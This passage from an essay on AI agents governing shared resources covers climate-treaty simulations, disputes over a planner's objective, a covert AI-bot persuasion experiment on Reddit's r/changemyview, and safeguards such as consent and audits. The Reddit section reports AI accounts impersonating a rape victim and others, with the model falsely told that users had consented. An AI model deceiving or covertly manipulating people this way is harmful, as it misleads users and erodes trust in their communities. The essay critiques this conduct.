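| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C | 0.32 |

Without a penalty for breaking promises, the simulated countries learned to free-ride. With a low penalty, they broke 5 to 15 of 69 promises, and with a medium one they broke none. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues concluded that a high penalty discourages ambitious promises. The promises did become smaller, but warming peaked at almost the same level under all three penalties. The study used only three training runs per penalty.

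Another way to make promises safer is to make them conditional. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and Pröschel, 2023) builds on a mechanism that makes each country's commitment depend on the others'. A country might bind itself to a 30 percent cut only if two neighbours bind themselves to 20 percent, which removes the risk of acting alone. The paper also suggests adding a recommender or planner, social factors, and groups other than governments to RICE-N.

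No people took part in these simulations, so they cannot show how negotiators would respond to an artificial agent. They are more useful for finding flaws in a proposed treaty before anyone signs it. Mila, a Canadian AI institute, hosts a competition based on RICE-N, set in a fictional world to emphasise the gap between simulation and reality. Its organisers warn that people need to understand the uncertainty before adopting any policy drawn from the simulation.

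### Why states would contest the objective

An agent that planned for real countries would need a single objective that covers all of them. Suppose two countries must cut 100 tonnes of emissions between them. Country A is rich, produced 80 percent of past emissions and can cut a tonne for $100. Country B is poor and can cut a tonne for $50.

| Objective | Cut by A | Cut by B | Cost to A | Cost to B |
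|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 0 tonnes | 100 tonnes | $0 | $5,000 |
| Equal cost for each country | 33 tonnes | 67 tonnes | $3,333 | $3,333 |
| Cuts in proportion to past emissions | 80 tonnes | 20 tonnes | $8,000 | $1,000 |

A has an obvious reason to favour the lowest total cost, and B to favour cuts in proportion to past emissions. They could do better by separating who makes the cuts from who pays. If B cut all 100 tonnes and A paid for 80 of them, A would spend $4,000 and B $1,000. But B would rely on A to keep paying, and A's government would have to defend the payments to its taxpayers. A planner could calculate these options but could not settle which is fair.

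JUSTICE, a larger simulation in the economics survey, has the same limitation. Its 57 regions pursue two goals, low temperatures and high global output. The researchers trained a hundred sets of policies, each with a different weighting of the two goals, and kept every set that no other set beat on both goals. Choosing among the sets they kept is a political decision.

Laboratory players accept the experimenter's objective when they sign up, and lose little if they dislike it. States can refuse to take part or leave later. They would also ask who built the agent, whose laws its developer must obey, and who could change its instructions. Voting would not settle these disagreements, because if each country had one vote, many small emitters could approve cuts for a few large ones. The large emitters could then leave, much as the richer players stopped investing when an allocator favoured the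 poorer majority. A few populous countries would dominate if votes were allocated by population instead.

The Paris Agreement avoids some of these disputes by letting countries make their own pledges. As Moll-Elsborg and colleagues note, it relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity, not on central sanctions. An adviser that each delegation controlled would fit this system better than a planner with authority over all of them. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) cites interviews in which humanitarian negotiators likewise preferred AI that helped them explore options but left the judgement to people.

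### Covert persuasion on Reddit

Who sets the assistants' objective matters in smaller groups too. The assistants in the flood game harmed cooperation when researchers instructed them to promote selfishness, and some operators would have a motive to give similar instructions. A company that sells water by volume, for instance, earns more when farmers use more. Even operators with good intentions can put their own aims ahead of the people they influence, as researchers at the University of Zurich did on Reddit.

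Researchers ran an experiment with secret AI bots on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum is a kind of commons because it is useful only while enough members make the effort to argue honestly. Its rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments. Ho (2025) reports in the Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers launched 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 were shadow-banned, which hid their posts from other users. The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

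The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the language model that users had given informed consent. It also reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months and earned 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people earn deltas for similar comments.

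The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that people who know about a persuasion experiment do not behave naturally. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher later received a formal warning, although the university considered the risks minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish.

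Later work weakens the claim that such research must be done without consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and obtained their informed consent. People can agree to some concealment without knowing when it will happen. The two experiments' results are hard to compare because people award a delta for a single argument, while the later study measured political views over two months.

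Individual consent would not have covered all the harm. The bots wrote only about 0.2 percent of the forum's daily posts, but discovering them gave members a reason to doubt the rest. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had valued the forum as "a safe human place", told the Washington Post that the experiment left him feeling violated. The researchers could have asked the moderators for consent on the community's behalf, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused.

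### Do the proposed safeguards work?

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult communities and disclose AI authorship, and to ban impersonation. The Zurich ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. These proposals address what went wrong, but nobody has yet shown how well they work.

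Participatory design, in which the people affected help to set an agent's objective, has a more substantial record. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the rule for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The old rule mainly considered waiting time and expected years of life, and the new one weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the change, but it took 20 years. Consultation can also favour groups with more time and money. AI mediation might speed up the process, provided it worked equally well for everyone. A model that predicts preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English would give them less influence in its simulated elections, possibly without their ever knowing.

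The pool experiments support publishing the rules, since players earned about as much under a simple rule they could read as under an opaque planner. But a published rule is easier to game. Some rules avoid this by removing the reward for lying. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and a rival bids $80. The buyer pays $80 after bidding either $100 or $150, and loses a worthwhile purchase by bidding $70, so the buyer gains nothing by hiding the true value. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that such guarantees depend on strong assumptions and are much harder to obtain in more complicated problems. If the managers of a commons cannot find a rule of this kind, they will have to check what people report.

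The right to leave protects people only if they know about the agent and have somewhere else to go. Reddit's users could have left the forum but did not know they had a reason to. Leaving can also weaken enforcement, since the simulated countries avoided high penalties by promising less. A group might therefore let members withdraw at fixed times, such as the end of a growing season, and hold them to the rules until then.

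Audits need access to an agent's instructions and the power to stop it. The Zurich ethics committee could not enforce its advice, and the bans on 21 of the 34 accounts left the other 13 running for months. Anyone who had checked the instructions against the study's consent records would have found the false statement about consent. Tessler and colleagues ran a more technical audit. They tested whether their mediator's statements leaned towards one side and whether any lean predicted how participants changed their minds, and found no evidence that it did. They were checking their own system, but they published their questions and data so that others could repeat the test.
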